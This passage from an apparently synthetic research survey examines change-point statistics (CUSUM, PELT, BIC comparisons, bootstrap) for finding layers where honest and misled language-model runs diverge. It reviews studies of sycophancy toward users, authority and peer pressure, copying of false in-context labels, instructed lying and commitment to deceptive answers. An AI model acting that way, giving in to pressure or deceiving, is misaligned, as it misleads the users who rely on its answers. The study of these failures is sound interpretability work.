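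Those scores come from each model's second-to-last layer. The drop for logical scope was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, while the drops for the other changes in meaning stayed small in every layer. Since the words in each pair of sentences don't change from layer to layer, Wu and Khosla take this growth as a sign that the measure detects more than a difference in vocabulary.

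## Finding an abrupt change along the layers

Computing any of these measures at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives a curve of 32 values. A researcher needs a rule for picking a layer from this curve before claiming, for example, that "the runs diverge at layer 16". Statisticians have devised many such rules, known as change-point methods, for data ordered in time, and the same formulas work for data ordered by depth.

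Calling a layer critical implies that the runs separate there and that they do so abruptly. Most change-point methods estimate only the location. They assume that an abrupt change exists and find where it fits best, so they can return a layer, usually the middle one, even when the curve climbs at a constant rate.

### Placing a single split

Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the curve, for example the excess dissimilarity at each layer. The simplest model gives $y$ one mean up to layer $k$ and another mean after it, plus independent noise of constant variance. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations from the overall mean:

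$$C_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (y_i - \bar{y})$$

If the early values lie below the overall mean and the later ones above it, $C_k$ falls until the change and then climbs back to zero. The layer with the largest $|C_k|$ is the estimated change point. To test whether there is any change, one computes

$$T = \frac{\max_k |C_k|}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ values. In a long series of independent values with no change, $T$ exceeds about 1.36 only 5 percent of the time.

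Least-squares segmentation tries every $k$, fits a separate mean on each side, and keeps the $k$ with the smallest squared error. Compared with a single mean for the whole curve, a split at $k$ reduces the squared error by

$$G_k = \frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,\big(\bar{y}_{>k} - \bar{y}_{\le k}\big)^2$$

CUSUM uses the same difference in means, since $|C_k|$ equals $\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\,|\bar{y}_{>k} - \bar{y}_{\le k}|$, but it favours the middle of the curve more strongly.

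Without the weight, the estimated change point tends to fall near an end of the series, where one of the two means is calculated from very few points and the difference is noisier. In a series of 32 independent values, the noise in the difference is nearly three times as large at $k=1$ as at $k=16$. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, used the unweighted difference to find when a small model begins to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences during training. They chose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the largest difference between the mean after it and the mean before it. They excluded a small fraction of checkpoints at each end, but many of their estimates still fall close to the start or finish of training. For sentences with causative verbs, this method put the change at step 30,000 of 30,800, while a second method put it at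 step 8,200.

### Placing several splits

With more than one change, the usual approach is to minimise a total cost,

$$\sum_{j=0}^{K} \mathcal{C}(\text{segment } j) + \lambda K$$

where $K$ is the number of change points, $\mathcal{C}$ measures how poorly a segment fits the model, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each additional change point. With squared error as the cost, the model is again a constant mean within each segment.

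Binary segmentation finds the best single split, then the best split within each part, and stops when no further split reduces the cost by more than the penalty. It is fast, but it never revises an early split. It can also miss the changes in a curve that rises and then returns to its old level, because any single split may leave two parts with similar means.

PELT, which stands for pruned exact linear time, finds the true minimum of the total cost. It computes the best cost $F(t)$ for the first $t$ layers from the best costs of shorter stretches:

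$$F(t) = \min_{s<t}\big[F(s) + \mathcal{C}(y_{s+1:t}) + \lambda\big], \qquad F(0) = -\lambda$$

It also permanently drops any starting point $s$ for which $F(s) + \mathcal{C}(y_{s+1:t}) \ge F(t)$, since that $s$ can never again give the best solution. This pruning saves time on series with millions of points. With 32 layers, any computer can check every option, so only the choice of $\lambda$ matters. When the cost is squared error, a common choice is $\lambda = 2\sigma^2 \ln n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

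Kernel change-point detection replaces squared error with

$$\mathcal{C}(y_{s:e}) = \sum_{i=s}^{e} \kappa(y_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{i,j=s}^{e} \kappa(y_i, y_j), \qquad \kappa(y,y') = e^{-\gamma\|y-y'\|^2}$$

This cost is low when the values in a segment resemble one another. It responds to changes in mean, spread or shape, and each $y_i$ can be a vector. The method assumes that the distribution stays constant within a segment, and it requires a value for $\gamma$. A segment of five layers provides very little information about a distribution.

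### A straight ramp with a "transition" at layer 16

Consider a curve that rises by the same amount at each of 32 layers, $y_\ell = \ell/32$. No layer is special. The total squared deviation from the mean is 2.66, and the best single split, after layer 16, brings it down to 0.66. The share of variance it removes is

$$1 - \frac{(n/2)^2 - 1}{n^2 - 1} = 1 - \frac{255}{1023} \approx 0.75$$

A researcher could truthfully report that one change point at layer 16 explains 75 percent of the variance. CUSUM also peaks at layer 16, where $T$ is 2.45, above the threshold of 1.36. The slope cancels out of $T$, so a very shallow ramp gives the same result if the noise is small enough. Another popular rule picks the first layer where the gap reaches half its final value, which is also layer 16.

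By contrast, the unweighted difference in means is exactly 0.5 on the ramp wherever the split falls, so the slightest noise determines the location.

PELT can find almost any number of change points in the same ramp, depending on the penalty. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, the common penalty is 0.017, and PELT finds six change points. Any penalty between 0.37 and 2.0 gives one change point, at layer 16, and a penalty above 2.0 gives none.

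*ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI in education, had this problem with monthly data. PELT found no break in the mix of topics at any penalty from 5 to 50. The researchers also used binary segmentation and an exact search, setting the number of breaks from one to five, and both methods returned the number set. They concluded that the topics drifted gradually. They may be right, but the penalties were very high for data made of proportions. If a fifth of all posts suddenly moved from one topic to another during the 36 months, adding a break would reduce the squared error by at most 0.72. That is below even the lowest penalty, so PELT would have missed the jump unless the researchers had rescaled the data first.

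### Comparing a step with a ramp

The remedy is to fit a ramp as well as a step and see which describes the curve better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) makes the comparison fair by charging each model for its parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln(\text{SSE}/n) + p \ln n$$

where SSE is the remaining squared error and $p$ the number of parameters. Lower is better. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) uses this formula to choose between one and six straight segments for curves that follow a model as its labelled data grows, and it includes the breakpoints in $p$.

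The table below shows the formula's results for two curves with noise of standard deviation 0.05. One is the ramp, and the other jumps from 0 to 1 after layer 16.

| Model | Parameters | BIC when the curve is a ramp | BIC when the curve is a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | −75 | −41 |
| Straight ramp | 2 | −185 | −81 |
| One step | 3 | −110 | −181 |

If a researcher compares only "no change" with "one step", the step scores 35 points better on a curve that has no step. Adding a ramp to the comparison reverses the conclusion. It is just as easy to mistake a real step for a ramp, because a straight line explains about 75 percent of the variance of a step in the middle of the network.

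Real curves often stay flat and then start to climb, so the comparison should also include a hinge, which is flat up to some layer and slopes after it. A hinge has a definite location but no jump. If a hinge at layer 12 fits best, we can say that the runs begin to separate there, but not that they switch there. Adding more flexible models carries the risk of choosing one with too many breakpoints. In simulations, *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) found that the uncorrected Akaike criterion (AIC), a close relative of BIC, tended to do this.

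Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, carried out a comparison of this kind over depth, although without misled runs. Rahbar trained linear probes on linguistic tasks, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, at every layer of 12 models. The study then compared a straight line, a step and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) as descriptions of probe accuracy:

$$f(\ell) = y_{\min} + \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell - \ell_0)}}$$

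Here $\ell_0$ is the midpoint and $\beta$ is the steepness. The sigmoid takes $4.39/\beta$ layers to go from 10 to 90 percent of its rise. Rahbar treats a step as established only if it fits better than the sigmoid by at least 4 points on a small-sample version of AIC, and otherwise calls the curve compatible with either. As a control, Rahbar shuffled the labels and refitted everything, and the average steepness dropped from 113.1 to 11.8.

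The control shows that the steepness depends on real linguistic structure, but the individual values are unreliable. By Rahbar's formula, a steepness of 113 means the whole transition takes 0.04 of a layer. Nobody can measure between layers, so the data can't distinguish a steepness of 20 from one of 200. Of 504 fits, 116 (23 percent) reached Rahbar's upper limit of 300, mostly where Rahbar had masked at least 80 percent of the input and probe accuracy was close to chance. The 95 percent interval for Gemma-2-9B runs from 91 to 270.

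Some analysts subtract a fitted line before looking for changes in the remainder. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does this, then runs PELT with a kernel cost on a series of successive runs. It requires at least three runs per segment and treats each boundary as only a candidate until another measurement also changes. Subtracting the line removes the ramp artefact, but it also removes most of a real step. For the jump from 0 to 1 above, the difference between the two halves shrinks from 1 to 0.25.

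### Why depth is a difficult axis

Gemma-2-9B has only 42 layers, and even open models with around 70 billion parameters have about 80. The curve has one point per layer, so adding questions to the dataset makes each value more precise but doesn't add points. With so few points, several statistical models often fit the curve about equally well.

The values also depend on one another. Because the residual stream is a running total, most of what separates the runs at layer 16 is still present at layer 17. Suppose the gap between the runs changes at each layer by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution. No layer then marks an abrupt change, but the gap still drifts and spends long stretches at different levels. A split in the middle of a 32-layer curve passes the CUSUM threshold if it removes 23 percent of the variance, and most random walks have a split that removes at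 least that much. The threshold assumes independent values, so a small p-value from it is weak evidence of an abrupt change here.

Changes near the first or last layers are harder to locate because there are few data points on one side of the change. *Note on a non-parametric method for change-point detection* (2025) tested bootstrap confidence intervals on simulated series. The intervals contained the true location about 95 percent of the time when the change came at the 30th point, but less often when it was small and came at the 10th. Leaving the first and last few layers out of the search avoids some false alarms, but rules out finding an early divergence.

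Averaging over prompts can hide abrupt changes. If the curves for 32 prompts each jump from 0 to 1, the first at layer 1, the second at layer 2 and so on, their average is exactly the ramp $y_\ell = \ell/32$. The BIC comparison would correctly favor a ramp for the average, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model changes its answer gradually.

### Increments, single prompts and the bootstrap

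Using layer increments, $d_\ell = y_\ell - y_{\ell-1}$, removes much of the dependence. On a ramp all the increments are equal, and on a step one of them accounts for the whole rise. A simple summary is the largest increment's share of the total rise, which is 1 for a step and 1/32, or about 3 percent, for the ramp.

Some increment will always be the largest, so its size needs a test. The researcher can reuse the label-swapping test for the excess over a neutral paraphrase, recording the largest increment of each recomputed curve, whichever layer it falls on. Recording the largest accounts for having searched all 32 layers. After a thousand repetitions, the real largest increment should exceed 95 percent of the recorded ones. Passing this test doesn't show that the increment is much larger than its neighbours, so the comparison with a ramp is still necessary.

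Estimating a change point for each prompt separately reveals differences between prompts that an average could hide. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) did something similar with cases in which language models failed realistic benchmarks. For each case, it found the layer where each component of an attribution score changed most. In one cluster of 13 cases, the median was layer 26 for two components, but the standard deviations were 2.2 and 6.8 layers. The medians alone would not have shown that the location was fairly consistent for the first component but not for the second.

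Chen and colleagues found a change that looks truly sharp. When they patched the honest run into their relabelled control prompt, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. They define the critical layer as the last one with a median recovery below 0.1. Any threshold from 0.050 to 0.131 picks the same layer, and so does a prompt-by-prompt version of the definition. If recovery had risen gradually, moving the threshold across that range would have shifted the critical layer by two or three layers.

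Bootstrapping over prompts can show how precisely the data determine a location. The researcher samples the prompts with replacement, recomputes the curve, applies the layer-picking rule, and repeats this many times. Prompts are a sensible unit to resample because they are roughly independent, whereas resampling layers would destroy their order. The procedure needs no new forward passes if the activations are stored.

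*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) shows how much scores from small samples can vary. It measured the separation between two kinds of prompt, in standard deviations, using 16 pairs of prompts. Across 14 models and three concepts, the median 95 percent interval was 3.36 units wide, and 62 percent of the intervals included the study's passing threshold of 3.5. The original scores were also systematically higher than the bootstrap medians, because the method uses the direction that best separates the particular pairs sampled. Picking the largest gap among 32 layers introduces the same upward bias.

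A bootstrap measures how consistently a rule picks the same layer when the prompts are resampled. A rule can be consistent even on a curve with no abrupt change. If the average over prompts is a clean ramp, the half-gap rule will return layer 16 in nearly every resample.

### Formal tests over training and text

Researchers have mostly applied formal change-point tests for language models to training checkpoints or to the tokens of a text. Rahbar ran the change-point algorithm PELT on the steepness values from 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, it found a change at training step 256, after which the average steepness rose from 39.6 to 66.0. It found no change in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where the values swung from about 291 to nearly zero. Manna and colleagues used both their difference in means and a kernel method, and the two often disagreed.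 For nine grammatical categories that the model learned late, the difference in means placed the change at step 20,367 on average, and the kernel method placed it at step 6,994.

Over tokens, the usual tool is a sequential version of CUSUM that has to raise an alarm while the text is still arriving:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\Big)$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the distributions of some feature before and after the change. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculated that no detector using that study's features could average a delay of less than about 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per token. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens for the hallucinations it caught, and it caught fewer than a third. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based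 Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used a similar statistic to find where an attack begins inside a prompt. They date the onset from the last time the sum was zero, since the alarm itself always comes late. Neither difficulty applies to layers, because a researcher has the whole curve before the analysis starts.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, look for the point where a model commits to a deceptive answer, but they search its written reasoning sentence by sentence rather than layer by layer. They keep the reasoning up to a given sentence, generate many continuations, and count how many end in deception.

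Formal tests for an abrupt change across layers seem to be very rare in comparisons of honest and misled runs. In the closest case, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained "honest" and "dishonest" versions of five models on correct and incorrect answers. Zolfaghari measured how the distance between their average activations changed from layer to layer, but did not formally test for an abrupt change. In four of the five models, a linear probe separated the two versions perfectly by layer 3, so its accuracy could not rise to reflect any later divergence. Fine-tuning also strongly changed the activations from layer 1, whatever the content of the training data, so the early separation isn't a good estimate of where honest and dishonest computations diverge.

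### Informal rules for picking a layer

Researchers usually use simple rules instead of tests. The table shows what several of these rules return for the 32-layer ramp with a final gap of 1.

| Rule | Result on the ramp |
|---|---|
| First layer with half the final gap | Layer 16 |
| First layer where the gap exceeds 0.03 and stays above it for three layers | Layer 1 |
| Layer with the maximum KL divergence | Layer 32 |
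| Layers with the largest quarter of norm changes | About 8 layers, which noise selects |
| Largest change between neighbouring layers | One layer, which noise selects |

Halawi and colleagues used the half-gap rule to place the divergence in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. A steady ramp from the first layer would give the same location, but it can't explain the result in Pythia-6.9B, where the accuracies diverged around layer 9 of 32. The location alone therefore doesn't settle whether the change was abrupt.

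The 0.03 rule is more sensitive to early changes, but the layer it returns depends on the size of the final gap. If the final gap on the ramp is 0.3 instead of 1, the rule returns layer 4, and if the final gap is 0.1, it returns layer 10. A stronger misleading prompt would therefore appear to act earlier than a weaker one, even though both curves climb steadily from the start.

The maximum-KL rule of Wang and colleagues picks the layer where the difference is largest, which is the last layer if the difference keeps growing. The location of the peak can also depend on the measure. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which compares three modes of sycophancy, the activations for the modes were most distinct at layer 18. For the two modes with a clear causal effect, that effect peaked at layers 22 and 26.

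The norm rule comes from *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves arithmetic word problems. The researchers averaged the length of the activation vectors at each layer and counted a "reasoning hop" wherever the change from the previous layer was at or above the 75th percentile of all the changes. Apart from ties, this rule always selects a quarter of the layers, so it gives 7 hops for any prompt in this 28-layer model. They report exactly 7.00 hops both with and without written step-by-step reasoning, but this match doesn't support their interpretation that the internal computation is similar in the two cases. When they added noise to each layer in turn, accuracy dropped most for the middle layers, especially layer 6, while the hops were all between layers 20 and 28.

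Other rules fix the number of transitions in advance. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the depth of eight models into three phases by looking for one bend in each half of a similarity curve, so it always finds two boundaries. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "change-point layers" as those with the lowest average CKA to their neighbours. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the largest shifts fell between layers 8 and 14 on every dataset. In a comparison of honest and misled runs, a change in those layers could therefore reflect a reorganisation that happens for any prompt.

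### HalluSAE's transition zone

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, tested the stability of their layer-picking rule unusually thoroughly. They compared hallucinated answers with factual ones in Gemma-2-9B, rather than misled answers with honest ones, but the method would transfer. They converted each activation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a combination of a few active features out of 131,072. At each layer, they then measured the squared distance from the average factual answer and took the gap in this distance between hallucinated and factual answers.

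Their transition zone begins at the first layer where the gap grows three times in a row and ends where the gap is largest. In a model with layers numbered 0 to 41, this rule gave a zone from layer 23 to layer 35. Of 42 variants of the rule, 30 gave the same zone. In 1,000 bootstrap resamples, the zone nearly always started at layer 23 and usually ended at layer 35, though it sometimes ended as late as layer 39. The resampled zones overlapped the original by 92.5 percent on average, where overlap is the number of layers in both zones divided by the number in either.

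The start falls at layer 23 in almost every resample. If each of the first 22 changes were independently as likely to be growth as shrinkage, a run of three growths would appear among them about 82 percent of the time. The consistent start at layer 23 therefore suggests that the average curve has a stable shape.

None of this shows that the change is abrupt. The gap rose from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, a factor of 20.7, but steady growth of 29 percent per layer would produce the same rise. On the straight ramp, the same rule would mark almost the entire network as a "transition zone", and a bootstrap would confirm it. Chen, Fan and colleagues support the boundaries with a large difference between the gaps before and inside the zone (p < 0.001), but they had already used those gaps to draw the boundaries. Their better evidence is a hallucination detector built on features from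 layers 23 to 35, which scored 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for the first 13 layers and 0.88 for the last 13. The zone evidently contains useful information about hallucination, but that could be true whether the gap opened suddenly or grew over a dozen layers.

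## The case for a single critical layer

In the simplest account of a misled run, the misleading part of the prompt has no effect on the answer until a certain depth. The honest and misled runs then diverge within one layer or a narrow band of layers, which is in the same place for most inputs. If this is right, a researcher has to find the band only once per model and could block the false answer there before it reaches the output. Studies of false examples, user opinions and peer pressure have each reached a version of this conclusion.

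### False examples

The idea goes back to Halawi and colleagues, who studied eight pretrained models, from Pythia-410M to GPT-NeoX-20B, and instruction-tuned versions of three of them. They used 14 text-classification datasets, ranging from film reviews to hate speech and news topics. For each model and dataset, they sampled 1,000 prompts and used the logit lens to decode a label at every layer. They then compared prompts whose examples had correct labels with prompts whose examples had rotated labels.

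The accuracy scores are calibrated because a model may be biased towards one label whatever the input. In a two-label task, an item counts as correct if the right label gets a higher probability than that label's median over the dataset. If the median for "negative" is 0.3, a negative review that gets 0.4 counts as correct, even though "positive" gets 0.6. Without this correction, the early layers did no better than the baseline on some datasets. Some of the early agreement between the two conditions therefore reflects only a slight shift in probability towards the right label.

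With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J's final accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with rotated labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that matched the rotation, so it was copying the false pattern rather than guessing at random.

In the early layers, accuracy was similar in both conditions. In later layers, it tended to keep rising with correct examples but fell with rotated ones. The critical layer is defined as the layer where the accuracy gap between the two conditions reaches half its final value.

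| Model | Total layers | Critical layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28 | 13–14, on all but two datasets |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13–17 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B-Instruct | 44 | 10–13 |

The critical layer's position differs between models, so the claim is that different datasets point to the same layer within one model. This agreement is impressive in GPT-J because news topics and paraphrased medical questions share little beyond the prompt format. It suggests that the location depends more on the model than on the subject matter.

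To explain the delay, Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model doesn't encode whether an example's label is correct until the critical layers, so only later attention heads can use that information when attending to the examples. They trace part of the effect to a few "false induction heads", which copy false labels from similar examples. In GPT-J, switching off all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with rotated labels from 37.4 to 47.6 percent and lowered accuracy with correct labels by only about one point. Switching off the MLPs in the same layers had almost no effect. The evidence from the other models was weaker. Switching off late heads raised accuracy by about four points in GPT2-XL and lowered it slightly in GPT-NeoX.

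The pattern also depends on the wording of the prompt. On one set of film reviews, accuracy with false examples rose and then fell for ten of the 15 prompt formats tested. Four showed no such effect, and with the remaining format the model did poorly even when the examples were correct.

### A user's opinion

Wang and colleagues found a similar split when a user names a wrong option. On average, the seven models they tested agreed with the user's false opinion 63.7 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. These rates include questions the models get wrong without any pressure. The researchers analyzed decision scores and did patching on only two of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

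Wang and colleagues' "decision score" is the rescaled logit described earlier, which gives the highest-ranked letter a score of almost 1 and the lowest-ranked a score of 0. In layers 1 to 10 of Llama, neither the correct option nor the user's option has a clear advantage, whether or not the prompt includes the user's opinion. Around layers 16 to 19, the honest run moves towards the correct option and the misled run towards the user's. They place this turning point at about layer 19 in Llama and at layer 22 in Qwen.

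They describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but their curves show that the correct option never gains a strong lead in the misled run, so there is no decoded answer to override. In the experiments with false examples, by contrast, the right label often led in the middle layers and lost that lead in later ones.

Wang and colleagues also report a second, deeper stage, in which the model's representations diverge. Their evidence is the KL divergence between the two runs, which they say peaks around layer 23 in Llama, four layers after the turning point. But they compute this divergence, like the decision score, from the outputs of the logit lens, and the two formulas alone could make a single, steadily strengthening preference look like two stages. Suppose that at layer 19 the correct letter leads each of the other three by 0.2 logits in the honest run, and the user's letter leads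 by the same amount in the misled run. The decision score of the correct letter is already 1 in the honest run and 0 in the misled run, the largest difference possible, while the KL divergence over the four letters is only 0.01. If both leads grow to 4 logits by layer 23, the scores stay the same and the divergence rises to 3.7.

Their patching experiment can't settle the matter because they patched Llama at layer 32, the last layer, where a patch transfers the other run's output. They now give this layer as the KL peak. Copying the honest state into the misled run reduced sycophancy by 36 percent, and the reverse patch raised it to 47 percent. The 47 percent is consistent with a transferred output, because Llama agrees with the user on 46 to 49 percent of questions when the user states an opinion and a level of expertise.

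### Peer pressure

Kumarappan and Mujoo provide much better causal evidence because they patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a range of depths. On 400 humanities questions, unanimous arguments from three named models lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. The table shows how much of that loss a patch from the honest run recovers.

| Layer patched | Gain in probability of the correct answer | Share of the gap |
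|---|---|---|
| 10–12 | None detectable | 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 | About 97% |

The high values at the deepest layers are inevitable, but the value at layer 18 is informative because the fourteen remaining layers don't undo the repair, even though their attention heads can still attend to everything the three peers wrote. The results at layers 10 to 12 are more ambiguous, because later heads could reintroduce the pressure after a patch there.

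Kumarappan and Mujoo then patched only what a single layer adds to the residual stream in the misled run. Restoring the attention output gained 0.230 at layer 14, most of the 0.289 gained by patching the whole stream there, and 0.547 at layer 17. The MLPs contributed nothing measurable at either layer. Restoring layer 16's own output made the result slightly worse, so the large gain from patching the whole stream there must come from earlier layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similar window, also dominated by attention, in Mistral-7B.

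### Flipped answers without an onset

Kumarappan and Mujoo also use the logit lens to locate the divergence, applying the 0.03 rule to the wrong answer's lead over the correct one. Under this rule, several kinds of pressure have no onset, even though they flip nearly half of the answers.

| Source of the false answer | Answers flipped | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| Software tool, weak arguments | 99.75% | Layer 14 |
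| Software tool, strong arguments | 98% | Layer 16 |
| Model's own earlier replies, strong arguments | 97.75% | Layer 17 |
| Three named peers, strong arguments | 75.75% | Layer 17 |
| User's blunt assertion, padded to the same length | 45.5% | None |
| User's blunt assertion | 44% | None |

The share of flipped answers comes from a classifier at layer 25, not from a count of the letters the model printed. The classifier checks whether the activation is closer to the typical honest activation for the wrong letter or for the correct one. Still, a probe at the last layer also shows a large effect, reading the correct letter on only 35.5 percent of questions under the user's blunt assertion.

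The missing onsets probably result from averaging. Kumarappan and Mujoo give one onset per condition, which suggests that they apply the rule to the average over questions. If 45 questions out of 100 flip completely and 55 don't move, the wrong answer's average lead at the last layer is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so no layer can satisfy the rule, however abruptly the 45 flipped. Their full results fit this explanation, since every condition with an onset flips at least 70 percent of answers and every condition without one flips at most 46 percent. An appendix gives an onset at layer 27 for the blunt assertion, although the main results list none. Measuring the onset only on flipped questions would avoid the problem.

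The same problem affects *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026). The researchers added a hint to medical questions that a person of stated rank favoured a particular wrong option. When that person was a board-certified physician, the hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. When the person had a lower rank, the hinted answer never overtook the correct one. Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority changes the strength of the override and not its location, but there is no crossing layer for lower-ranking people to compare with the physician's.

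### How well the locations agree

The best argument for a critical layer is that three research groups, using different questions and different sources of pressure, found the divergence in much the same part of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The decoded answers separate at layers 16 to 19 when a user gives an opinion, and at layer 17 under a physician's hint or peer pressure. Patching, which doesn't depend on decoding, gives layers 14 to 18 under peer pressure.

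Evidence from models instructed to lie supports a single critical layer less clearly. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told the much larger LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie on true-false questions, and found a narrow band of five layers, out of 80, that seemed especially important. However, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that lying in Qwen2.5-7B happens at layers 13 to 23, somewhat later than in a Llama model. Its experiments disabled components in five neighbouring layers at a time, so a single critical layer would affect five neighbouring windows, which is too few to explain a range of eleven layers.

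### What a sharp average curve implies

A sharp jump in average recovery is good evidence that recovery on individual questions jumps at the same layer. If every question's recovery rises from 0 to 1 without falling, the average can jump at a layer only if most of the individual curves jump there too.

Chen and colleagues give the clearest example of a sharp transition. When they patched the honest run into their relabelled control prompt, no question in Llama reached 50 percent recovery by layer 16, but median recovery was above 66 percent two layers later. Recovery rose just as sharply after layer 17 in Mistral-7B and layer 27 in Gemma-2-9B. These results rule out averaging as the cause of the sharpness.

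The rise under peer pressure is less sharp, taking about four layers. This could mean that each question flips suddenly at its own depth or that all of them change gradually. Measuring the rise in probabilities may also make it look steeper than it is. Suppose patching raises the correct answer's logit lead over a single rival in equal steps, from −6 at layer 8 to +6 at layer 20. The probability of the correct answer would rise from 0.12 at layer 12 to 0.88 at layer 16, so about three quarters of the total rise would occur in those four layers. Since Kumarappan and Mujoo measured probabilities, a slow change in the logits could have produced much of their narrow window.

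A more serious objection is that the sharp layer may have nothing to do with being misled. The control prompt contains no opinion, so the jump at layer 17 marks the depth at which Llama settles on a letter for any reason. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of jump in ordinary multiple-choice answering. They patched between two versions of a question that differed only in the position of the correct option. In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the state after layer 24 determined the letter. Layer 24 was also key on a second, much harder dataset. The critical-layer view predicts that misled runs will share a single location across datasets, but this study found one when both runs were honest.

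The decoded curves are open to the same objection. A probe or lens can't detect a switch away from the correct answer before it can read the correct answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo trained probes on honest runs, and their accuracy on the correct letter was 33 percent at layer 9, 41 percent at layer 14 and 80 percent at layer 19, where chance is 25 percent. (They took these readings without the forced opening words of the reply, but report the same jump with them.) Decoded answers could hardly diverge much before that jump, no matter when the pressure took effect. In Chen and colleagues' honest runs, the correct letter first becomes readable at layer 17 in Llama and layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B, the same layers where Joswin and colleagues saw the physician's answer take over.

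Halawi and colleagues' results, which involve words rather than letters, can be read similarly. They note that on several other measures, the gap between correct and false examples appears as the model starts to assign probability to the permitted labels.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) proposes that models answer multiple-choice questions in two stages, first selecting an option and then binding it to its symbol, such as A or B. If so, a sharp change in the answer letter could come several layers after the model has made its choice.

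The runs also seem to differ in relevant ways before the supposed critical layer. When Chen and colleagues patched the honest run into runs misled by a user's opinion, recovery began around layer 12, well before the jump at layer 17. Kumarappan and Mujoo could partly predict from the activations which answers would flip under pressure from named peers. Their predictions scored 0.69 at layer 10 and 0.82 at layer 13, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that success may come from recognising questions on which the model is easily swayed, rather than from the pressure itself. A detector that pooled four kinds of pressure reached 0.85 at layer 8, but its task was easier. Two of the four kinds flip nearly every answer, so recognising the kind of pressure would be enough to predict many of the flips.

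### The critical layer as a bottleneck

The best reply is to grant that the misleading text influences the model before the critical band and that the band also produces honest answers. On this view, the band is a bottleneck, because the text's influence can enter the network at various depths but has to pass through the band to change the answer.

Two further experiments by Kumarappan and Mujoo support this. In the first, they varied how many of four peers argued for the wrong answer, from none to all, and whether the arguments appeared in a user's message or as the model's own earlier replies. They patched at ten depths in each case. Wherever the pressure had an effect, recovery rose across layers 14 to 18. The kind and amount of pressure changed the height of the curve but not its position. This is better evidence for a fixed location than the onset rule provides, because recovery doesn't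 require the wrong answer to lead on average.

The second experiment compared two kinds of pressured run on 50 questions. In one, all three peers argued for the wrong answer. In the other, one peer argued for the correct answer, which kept the correct answer's average probability at 0.84. Copying the state from the unanimous run into the run with a dissenter at layers 14 to 18 lowered that probability to 0.60, while copying it at layers 10 to 12 changed it by less than 0.015. The reverse patch at layers 14 to 18 raised the correct answer's probability in the unanimous run from 0.18 to 0.60. Both runs contain three peers' arguments in a similar format, so a difference in prompt length can't explain the result.

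The bottleneck still seems to contain more than one step. Attention at layers 14 and 17 has large effects of its own, while layer 16 mostly passes on what it receives. Layer 17 is also where Llama's honest answers become readable, so its heads may just be retrieving whichever answer the model is about to give. Layer 14 comes too early for that, so its heads are better candidates for bringing in the peers' false answer.

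## The case for several stages of divergence

If the critical band is a bottleneck, the misleading text must have affected the model before that band. On the staged view, this earlier effect is the real divergence. Attention heads carry the misleading signal to the answer position well before an answer forms there, and the following layers combine it with what the model retrieves about the question. The two runs differ in a way the logit lens can detect only at the end of this process. On this view, the sharp layer is where the model settles on an answer, whether or not it has been misled.

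### Changing the answer without misleading the model

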